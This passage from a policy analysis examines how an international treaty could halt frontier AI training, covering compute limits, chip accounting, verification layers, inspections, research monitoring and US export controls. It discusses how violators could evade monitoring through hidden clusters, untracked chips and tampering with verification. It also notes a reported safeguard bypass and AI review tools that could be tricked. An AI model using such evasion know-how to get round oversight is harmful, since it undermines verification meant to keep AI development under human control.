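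The case for restricting research is stronger the longer the halt must last. For a pause of two or three years, governments could probably manage by lowering the cap often, unless progress was close to the fastest estimate. For a halt lasting decades, which the MIRI team has in mind, governments would need either to slow research or to monitor ordinary computers. Restricting research seems less intrusive, though some research would probably evade the restrictions.

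### Models that already exist

A limit on training applies only to future training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had publicly released the weights of many of them. In their draft, Scher and colleagues let people keep using these models because no inspector could recall every copy.

The post-training limit is meant to stop large improvements to existing models, but people can also make a model more useful without changing its weights. They can write better instructions, connect it to other software or let it compute for longer. The draft's definition of training leaves out all of these.

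Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Later models are considerably more capable, so that judgement needs rechecking before anyone signs the treaty. If an existing model could do much of the work of AI research, the treaty would also have to control how people use AI. Inspectors would then need to know what a data centre's customers were asking its models, which is far more intrusive than checking whether the data centre is training a new one.

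Miotti's stricter treaty would ban possessing or using any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as developing one. This closes the gap in theory, but it would make criminals of many people who have already downloaded such a model legally.

### Whom the rule binds

The rule has to bind governments first and reach companies through them. In the MIRI draft, each member promises not to carry out forbidden training or permit it anywhere in its jurisdiction. Under the draft's article on research, if a company in one country hires an engineer in another to run chips in a third, all three governments are responsible for stopping any prohibited research.

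The rule should bind armed forces as well. Miotti's treaty covers civilian and military AI by name, and Scholefield and colleagues want theirs to do the same. If the rule exempted defence projects, a government could continue a forbidden programme by moving it to a military laboratory. The MIRI draft sets limits with no military exception, but it lets the technical body use more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites. This is a sensible compromise, although a treaty should still name armed forces and intelligence agencies so that no government can claim they were left out.

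Bilge's treaty and the MAGIC plan would exempt an international laboratory from the rule, but Scholefield and colleagues would not. Their approach is the safer starting point, because an international laboratory could lose control of a model as easily as a private one.

In November 2026, the United States and China reached an unwritten understanding on a much narrower military rule. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he also said the agreement covered any military decision made with AI, which is a much broader promise. Nobody can check which version the leaders accepted, or what counts as "major" or "involved".

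Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would arguably still count as involved. The understanding, as Bessent described it, also covers only the use of AI in military decisions, so either army could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

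## Checking compliance: chips, training runs and research

Inspectors could check a limit on training compute more easily than the unwritten understanding on military AI, because they can count and monitor the chips that do the training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, set out four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

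- The chips at declared data centres did the work their operators reported.
- That work followed the rules.
- Those chips did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large cluster that they have not declared.

A violator has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters. A rational violator would build a hidden cluster, so the whole system would have about a 30% chance of catching the violation, however much governments spent on monitoring declared sites.

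### Declaring and counting the chips

The MIRI draft would give each government 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and send the technical body a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for the technical body's approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction, because someone might repair it and use it elsewhere.

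Officials would then compare the registers with manufacturers' records. The calculation resembles the one for nuclear material:

Unaccounted-for chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found

For a single country, officials would add imports and subtract exports. The records would come from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from firms such as Dell that build chips into servers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project probably at some point bought its chips through a channel that left records. To protect commercial information, foreign inspectors could check only a sample of the sales records.

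The result will never be exactly zero, even if everyone is honest. Small clusters stay off the registers, and sellers lose paperwork. Smuggling will add to the gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025, so the accounts would start with a large and uncertain shortfall.

### What a 1% error could hide

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors cannot account for 1% of them. If someone gathered those 100,000 chips in one place and used them at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform:

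100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that speed they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

Ten million is a round number for illustration, and the real stock is probably larger. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, though some were slower than an H100, and its sales have grown rapidly since. With a larger stock, the same percentage error is more dangerous because it represents more chips.

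| World stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% of the stock | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| 40 million | 400,000 | 1.8 hours | 7 days |

AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, the 8 kg of plutonium that might be enough for a bomb. One way to define it would be the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run within a month, the IAEA's traditional deadline for detecting a loss of fresh plutonium. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 1,000 H100s. A 1% error in a stock of 10 million H100s would then be about 100 significant quantities, compared with ten for a 1% error at a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

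To keep the error below one significant quantity, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.01% of the chips, which seems unachievable while smuggled chips are in circulation. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a significant quantity would be about 100,000 chips, and an accounting error of 1% might be tolerable. A lower limit therefore gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to verify.

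A gap in the accounts is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone has built a secret data centre. Chips scattered among thousands of small owners would be hard to use for a single training run. If someone brought 100,000 H100s together, the chips would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size is difficult to hide.

### Moving clusters to supervised sites

Under the MIRI draft, the largest data centres would stay where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Ownership of the chips would not change in either case. Governments would avoid spreading chips over more sites than can be monitored, and inspectors might need to be able to get from an international airport to any site within 12 hours. Concentrating the chips would also make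 them easier to disable if a government broke the agreement.

An appendix to the draft estimates how soon officials could register clusters of different sizes. It uses the MIRI team's assumption that chips are faster, so its training times are shorter than those above.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When officials could register it | Best ways for foreign inspectors to find it |
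|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

Officials would register clusters of every size except the largest at about the time those clusters could first finish a training run at the limit. However, according to the appendix, officials would probably take until the second year to find the smallest clusters. The treaty text requires all of them to be found within 120 days, so a government could be in breach despite doing its best.

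Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which governments would declare their sites in stages: those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then smaller sites. They worry this would give states more time to hide chips. The staged timetable still seems better, because a deadline that nobody can meet would make it harder to tell a slow government from a dishonest one.

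### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each a set of methods that could in principle confirm all four claims, so one layer might catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chips keep signed records of what they ran | Needs research; current features are probably hackable |
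| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs research and new equipment |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of how hard the chips worked | Needs research and new equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
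| National intelligence | Governments use satellites, informants and intercepted communications | Already in use |

Security features inside the chip would give inspectors the clearest view. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could log the chip's work. Another, Confidential Computing, lets several parties feed encrypted data into a program they have all examined. The hardware runs the program without showing anyone the data, and digitally signs the result to prove it came from that program. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

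But researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing features able to resist secret tampering by a capable government would take two to five years. Adding them to existing chips could take another year or two.

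Separate devices avoid the need to trust the chip. For example, an operator could submit a record of a training run, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on their own computers to see whether they got roughly the same results. If a fraction *f* of the pieces were false and inspectors repeated *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece would be:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

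If a tenth of the record is false, repeating 30 pieces has about a 96% chance of catching at least one false piece. This assumes that a false piece always fails the test, but researchers have not yet found a reliable way to detect code and data designed to pass it.

Repeating the declared work would not show whether the chips had also done something else. To check that, inspectors would estimate the total computing from the power meters and subtract what the operator had declared. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so a 10% error in the estimate would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to hide a training run at the MIRI limit.

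Baker and colleagues designed the six layers to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, but the MIRI draft also bans smaller projects. At 40% of their rated speed, 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, nine times the draft's limit. Inspectors who met the RAND standard could therefore still miss a smaller run that the draft forbids.

Using several layers helps, but less so if they fail for the same reasons. If each of the six layers had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they were independent, together they would catch about 88% of violations. But the whistleblower, interview and intelligence layers all become weaker when a project has a small and loyal staff. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the figure would fall to 76%. They are also the only layers ready for use today, and with the same 30% chance each, alone they would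 catch between 30% and 66% of violations, depending on how independent they are.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also concludes that checks on chip use need significant research. He lists the Oxford Martin report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) among efforts to identify or build such checks.

Until the technology is ready, the MIRI draft would rely on inspectors with continuing access to the sites, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Governments could also connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data for training than for answering users' questions, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical but still allow chatbots to run. The cables are cheap and easy to inspect, though better methods of training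 over slow connections would make this limit less effective. If the technical body could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. That rule would be expensive for cloud companies, giving them a strong reason to help develop better monitoring.

### Inspecting suspected sites

Heat, power lines or construction work might reveal large hidden clusters. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Aluminium smelters also use a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all of them to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

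The draft lets a government that suspects another ask for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The host and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors.

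These deadlines are short by the standards of arms control, but they allow six days, five for an answer and one for access, in which about 5,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would often arrive too late to stop the run, but they could still find the hardware, since racks and cooling equipment for thousands of chips are hard to remove unnoticed. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents should therefore be a violation in itself, whatever its owner says it was for. Otherwise inspectors would have to prove what the chips had computed, possibly after someone had deleted the files.

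Inspections are most vulnerable at the approval stage, where either the United States or China could block them. Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by an international judge whom the host country had agreed to appoint. A standing judge would be harder to obstruct than a council acting by consensus, but it is unclear whether either country would let such a judge authorise a search of a military base.

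### Questioning researchers and checking their work

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training because research needs much less equipment. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett that estimated how much computing was used to develop the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. By its estimate, developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of these methods. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so much forbidden research could take place on hardware that is legal to own.

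There are some reasons for optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them. Relatively few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

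He lists 28 measures that could help governments check research, though a few prevent violations instead of detecting them. He thinks the most effective measures against secret projects are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which governments could use immediately. The US financial regulator offers a model for rewards, paying informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and more than $2 billion in total since 2010. Someone who informs on an AI project might have to flee the country, so the MIRI draft adds asylum for informants and their families.

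Interviews are also ready for use. Both the MIRI draft and Scher would let officials from a researcher's own country oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors, but someone working on a secret government project is unlikely to admit it in front of that government. A private interview might work better, with a recording kept under seal in case of a complaint. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. At most, a poor result would justify further questions.

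Companies that had worked on frontier AI would face closer supervision. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, or several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that the company was doing no forbidden research. These statements would cost almost nothing, but a company determined to cheat could choose employees who were willing to lie.

Scher has more hope for AI tools that read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would keep most of the company's secrets from human inspectors. Inspectors would need to know that the tool had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. He also recommends reviewing the code of training runs on supervised clusters for new methods. A team that had secretly developed a method on a few chips would probably want a large cluster to exploit it. The review would stop the team from using a supervised cluster,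 but not a secret one.

AI systems that can do research would weaken many of these checks, because a secret project would need fewer people and so have fewer potential informants and interviewees. Scher notes that automated researchers would be easy to copy and harder to detect than human ones, although closely monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections. He considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem, particularly if capable automated researchers exist before an agreement begins. This is a strong argument for setting up chip accounting early, because it is the main check that does not depend on informants or interviews.

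A government could also misuse this monitoring to persecute critics or suppress legitimate science, so monitoring individuals should require a stated reason and a right of appeal. Scher considers whistleblower channels among the methods least prone to such abuse.

### The conflict between transparency and security

Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets, a problem that also arose in the test-ban talks of 1963. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its account of this problem on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see it as the main reason arms control agreements are so rare. The host may decide that an arms race is safer than letting inspectors see too much, but the other side cannot trust the result if they see too little.

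Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, found that the conflict depends on two features of the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. When the technology is in use throughout the economy and the armed forces, a closer look reveals more secrets. AI in general has both problems. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but argue that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centres. They also argue that the economy would not depend on superintelligence, since nobody would have built it yet. They propose keeping the clusters used for such training away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could examine the training clusters without seeing the military systems.

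Separation would help, but it is harder than the proposal suggests. The companies most likely to build a superintelligence also sell AI to businesses and governments. They can use the same kinds of chips for training and for serving customers, and their methods for training commercial models are among the secrets they most want to protect. Satellite images can show that a data centre is large, but not what it is doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with far less computing.

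Other remedies limit what information inspectors can take away. Baker and colleagues describe a shared computer cluster with two sets of guards. The inspectors would supply and run the machines, so they could trust the results. The host would control the building's communications and search people as they left, so that only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" got out. Monitoring devices could follow the same principle, with a simple published design that both sides had examined and no internet connection.

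A strict limit on how much data each test can release protects a model's weights well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so a thief limited to a kilobyte per test would need a billion tests to copy it. The limit protects ideas much less well, because a valuable training method might fit on a page. The content of the tests is also a problem, because a host that can read the inspectors' questions in advance can prepare a model to pass, while a host that cannot read them has to trust that they do not extract more than they should.

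The MIRI draft adds to the risk by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. A Japanese or French company would therefore have to assume that anything the inspectors learned could reach the governments of its strongest foreign competitors. Sharing only the conclusions by default, and the evidence when someone disputes them, would be easier for other countries to accept. But the United States and China want the raw evidence so that they do not have to trust the technical body.

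How much transparency an agreement needs depends on what governments think they would gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each side would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other was doing so. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both comply and 1 if both race. A state that races alone scores 2, and the one that complied scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side is complying, then complying is the better choice when:

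10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9

On these numbers, a government needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival is complying, so even poor verification would be enough. This threshold depends heavily on the scores. If a government valued racing alone at 9, because it was fairly sure it could control a superintelligence, it would need to be more than 50% confident. If it valued racing alone above 10, it would race even if it were certain that its rival was complying, and verification would help only by exposing it to punishment. Fairly light inspections could therefore be enough for governments that fear superintelligence, but those that see it as a prize would need much stricter ones and be more inclined to refuse them.

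### What should count as a pass, a doubt or a violation

Inspectors will rarely have complete proof of compliance or violation, so the treaty should specify in advance how to treat different kinds of evidence. The table gives one possible standard.

| Subject | Pass | Doubt | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers | The unexplained gap is smaller than the agreed significant quantity | A larger gap, or records that contradict each other | An undeclared cluster above the size limit, or a knowingly false register |
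| Chip use | Repeated samples match, and declared work explains the power use | An unexplained mismatch | A confirmed run above the limit without permission, or deliberate tampering with monitors |
| Suspected site | Inspectors enter on time and find nothing forbidden | The host delays them or closes off an area without offering other evidence | The host refuses entry after the deadline, or inspectors find a forbidden cluster |
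| Research | Records, interviews and code reviews agree | One credible but unsupported report, or a model that performs better than its declared training can explain | Records of forbidden experiments, confirmed by an independent source |

The middle category matters because even good tests produce many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites are cheating, and a test flags 90% of cheating sites but also 5% of honest ones. It would flag nine cheating sites and about 50 honest ones, so a flagged site would have only about a 15% chance of cheating. If a second, independent test also flagged the site, the chance would rise to about 77%, and a third would raise it to 98%. One failed test should lead to more tests, and failures on several different kinds of test could justify a finding of violation.

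A refusal to cooperate needs firmer treatment than a doubt, because otherwise a government that was hiding something would always do better to refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could make refusal itself a violation, and that inspectors could presume it conceals a more serious one. The host should still be able to protect an unrelated secret by offering other evidence that settles the question, such as power records for a room that inspectors may not enter.

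Inspectors must also decide who is responsible for a violation, because a company may break the rules without its government's knowledge. According to Baker and colleagues, reporting duties could help inspectors tell whether the government was involved, because a host government should usually discover a violation on its territory before they do. A government that promptly reports the company is probably not involved, but one that says nothing about a large cluster that has been drawing power for months probably is.

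Doubts about compliance should not stay unresolved indefinitely. Baker and colleagues list steps inspectors could take, in order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause for the chips concerned, and partial penalties. At a supervised site, the pause could come early, since switching the chips off does no permanent damage. At a suspected secret site, inspectors may have nothing to switch off, so an unanswered question should lead directly to an inspection.

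## Controlling the supply of chips and models

Inspectors can account for chips only in countries that let inspectors in. If a member sold 1,000 H100s to a country outside the agreement, the buyer could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and the agreement wouldn't bind it. Members therefore need common rules on sales to non-members, and every supplier has to apply them, or a customer refused by one country will buy from another.

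### Where the supply chain is narrow

A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits of an AI chip, and a factory prints them on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Printing the finest patterns requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Packaging firms join the processor to its memory, and server makers build the result into computers. Many of these computers go into data centres whose owners rent them out over the internet.

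| Stage | Main suppliers | How few there are |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | One dominant company |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | One company with about 90% of the market for the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Two or three dominant companies |
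| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist contractors | Few for the most advanced work |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro and others | Many |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms | Many, across dozens of countries |

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. The main exception to this concentration is China's emerging domestic supply chain. Scher and colleagues would begin by monitoring memory and processor factories, every later step up to the finished server, and key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

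Monitoring has to start inside the factory because processors are small enough to steal in large numbers. A wafer holds roughly 60 processors the size of the one in an H100, and factories move wafers in boxes of 25. Even if a quarter of the processors were faulty, one missing box would contain more than the 1,000 needed to complete a forbidden training run within a month. A thief would still need memory and advanced packaging, so it helps to monitor those separately.

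### The MIRI draft's rules on production and transfer

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would track every new AI chip from manufacture to installation at a declared site. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit yearly production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Sales rules would depend on the product and the buyer.

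| Product | Sale to a member | Sale to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval by default, with tracking | Refusal by default |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Refusal by default |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's authorisation |

The draft is stricter about equipment than about chips because AI chips usually last only a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then withdrew could keep making chips for much longer.

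The draft's restriction on other advanced chips covers any chip made on a 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011, or a better one. Read literally, it would require authorisation to sell almost any modern smartphone to a non-member. Negotiators could probably drop most of this restriction at little risk, because the draft's definition of AI chips can already include other hardware that people could repurpose for AI.

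Factory monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, it let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips fit in a suitcase, so checks at a chip factory would have to be much more thorough.

### How the existing supplier groups work

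Governments already coordinate sales of dangerous goods through supplier groups that are not based on treaties. Members agree by consensus on a list of goods, write it into their own export laws, and each decide for themselves whether to license a sale. They also tell one another about sales they have refused. Nobody can punish a member that ignores the guidelines.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 its members, who now number 48, have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country without recognised nuclear weapons unless all its nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards. This rule kept India out of most nuclear trade until 2008, when members exempted it at American urging. China has also supplied reactors to Pakistan, arguing that a deal it made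 before joining the group covered them. The worst leak came through the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member.

Governments formed the Australia Group in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, because Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The group's 43 members control exports of such ingredients, dangerous pathogens and the equipment to handle them. As in the nuclear group, a member is expected to consult the government that refused a sale before approving a similar one. These controls made legal purchases harder, but a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, kept supplying Iraq with an ingredient of mustard gas until 1988. Export controls also don't cover domestic purchases, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo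 bought the ingredients for its sarin inside Japan.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses, is looser. A member may approve a sale that another has refused and report it afterwards. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, let any Western member veto another's sale to the communist bloc, but companies still broke its rules. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

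Wassenaar's list includes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has used its licensing power to keep them out of China since 2019. But Russia is one of the group's 42 members, and consensus has been hard to reach since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have started adopting matching national controls on newer technologies without waiting for the group to agree.

All three groups made forbidden goods slower and more expensive to obtain, which is useful if a treaty only needs to delay buyers. But determined buyers found dishonest traders or suppliers outside the groups. An equivalent group for AI chips would need to include both Taiwan and China. Taiwan belongs to none of the three groups, and China belongs only to the nuclear one.

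### American chip controls in 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and, in December 2024, to high-bandwidth memory, including some goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips, and did so through data centres in other countries, including in Southeast Asia.

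A rule released on 16 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They must ask about the data centre's customers and who controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not answer, the law presumes the exporter knew of the forbidden use. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

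The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or preapproved companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says about 40 countries already faced such requirements. Some chip factories and packaging firms now need licences too, depending on who designed the chip.

The rental limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit equals:

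12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40% of their rated speed, these chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. The American rule could therefore slow a Chinese company's largest projects but still allow training that the MIRI draft forbids. American companies can train at any scale under the rule, since its purpose is to hold back particular countries.

Selling somewhat older chips directly to China has become easier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The exporter must show that American customers have enough supply and that the buyer will screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use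 in the United States. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. Together, these could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half, since an H200 computes as fast as an H100.

Under the January rule, a company in China could apply for H200s with some hope of approval, but its subsidiary in another country still faced a presumption of denial. BIS confirmed in May that such subsidiaries need licences wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

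### Export controls on a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls against two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

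National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them.

The order shows that a government can quickly shut off a model that runs only on its developer's servers. This would not work if people had already downloaded the weights. The November chip rule also removed a standing control, dating from January 2025, on exports of certain model weights. The United States can still act against an individual model, as it did in June, but companies have less warning of what it will restrict. Foreign governments have seen that Washington can cut off their access to an American model without giving reasons,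 which is an argument for making such decisions under agreed rules.

### Pax Silica and the Chinese government's objections

Pax Silica is an American-led group, founded in December 2025, that aims to make technology supply chains more secure. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology (VOA, 2026). The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

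The declaration sets up a shared security framework but falls well short of a common export policy. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, have not signed it. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed just before the United States announced new licence requirements for chips going to both countries.

Chinese officials object to the controls. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, from the same state newspaper, quotes the foreign ministry calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Another foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about Pax Silica, said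 China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

China can also retaliate, because chipmakers and other manufacturers depend on its minerals. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments later shelved those measures. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures again in November 2026. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire the same month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

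### Controls against a rival or with it

During the Cold War, the United States used export controls against the Soviet Union through CoCom, which tried to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. It also worked with the Soviet Union in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the two countries helped found to keep nuclear technology from everyone else. They could cooperate on nuclear exports fairly easily because both already had nuclear weapons. A shared policy on AI chips would be harder to agree on, because it would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

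Controls aimed at China may preserve an American lead for some years. They also leave fewer advanced chips in China for inspectors to find later, and give the United States something to offer in a negotiation. Trump has suggested, according to CNA, that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. That would be consistent with preserving the lead, since the chips would no longer be the best available.

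The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip supply. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from selling processors for a Chinese supercomputer. The next year China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese-designed processors, although work on them had begun before the ban. Huawei is now trying to catch up with Nvidia. If it succeeds, a future treaty would have to monitor a second supply chain, and China would have less need of what the United States could offer.

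The dispute could also make a treaty harder to negotiate. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the dispute over hardware would affect the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety.

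The MIRI draft would treat China as a partner. Shipments of Nvidia's best chips to supervised Chinese sites would be approved by default, reversing current American policy. The United States would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and China would gain one over sales to other members. Both countries would be taking a risk, since China might accumulate chips and then withdraw, and the United States might use its veto to keep China dependent on foreign factories.

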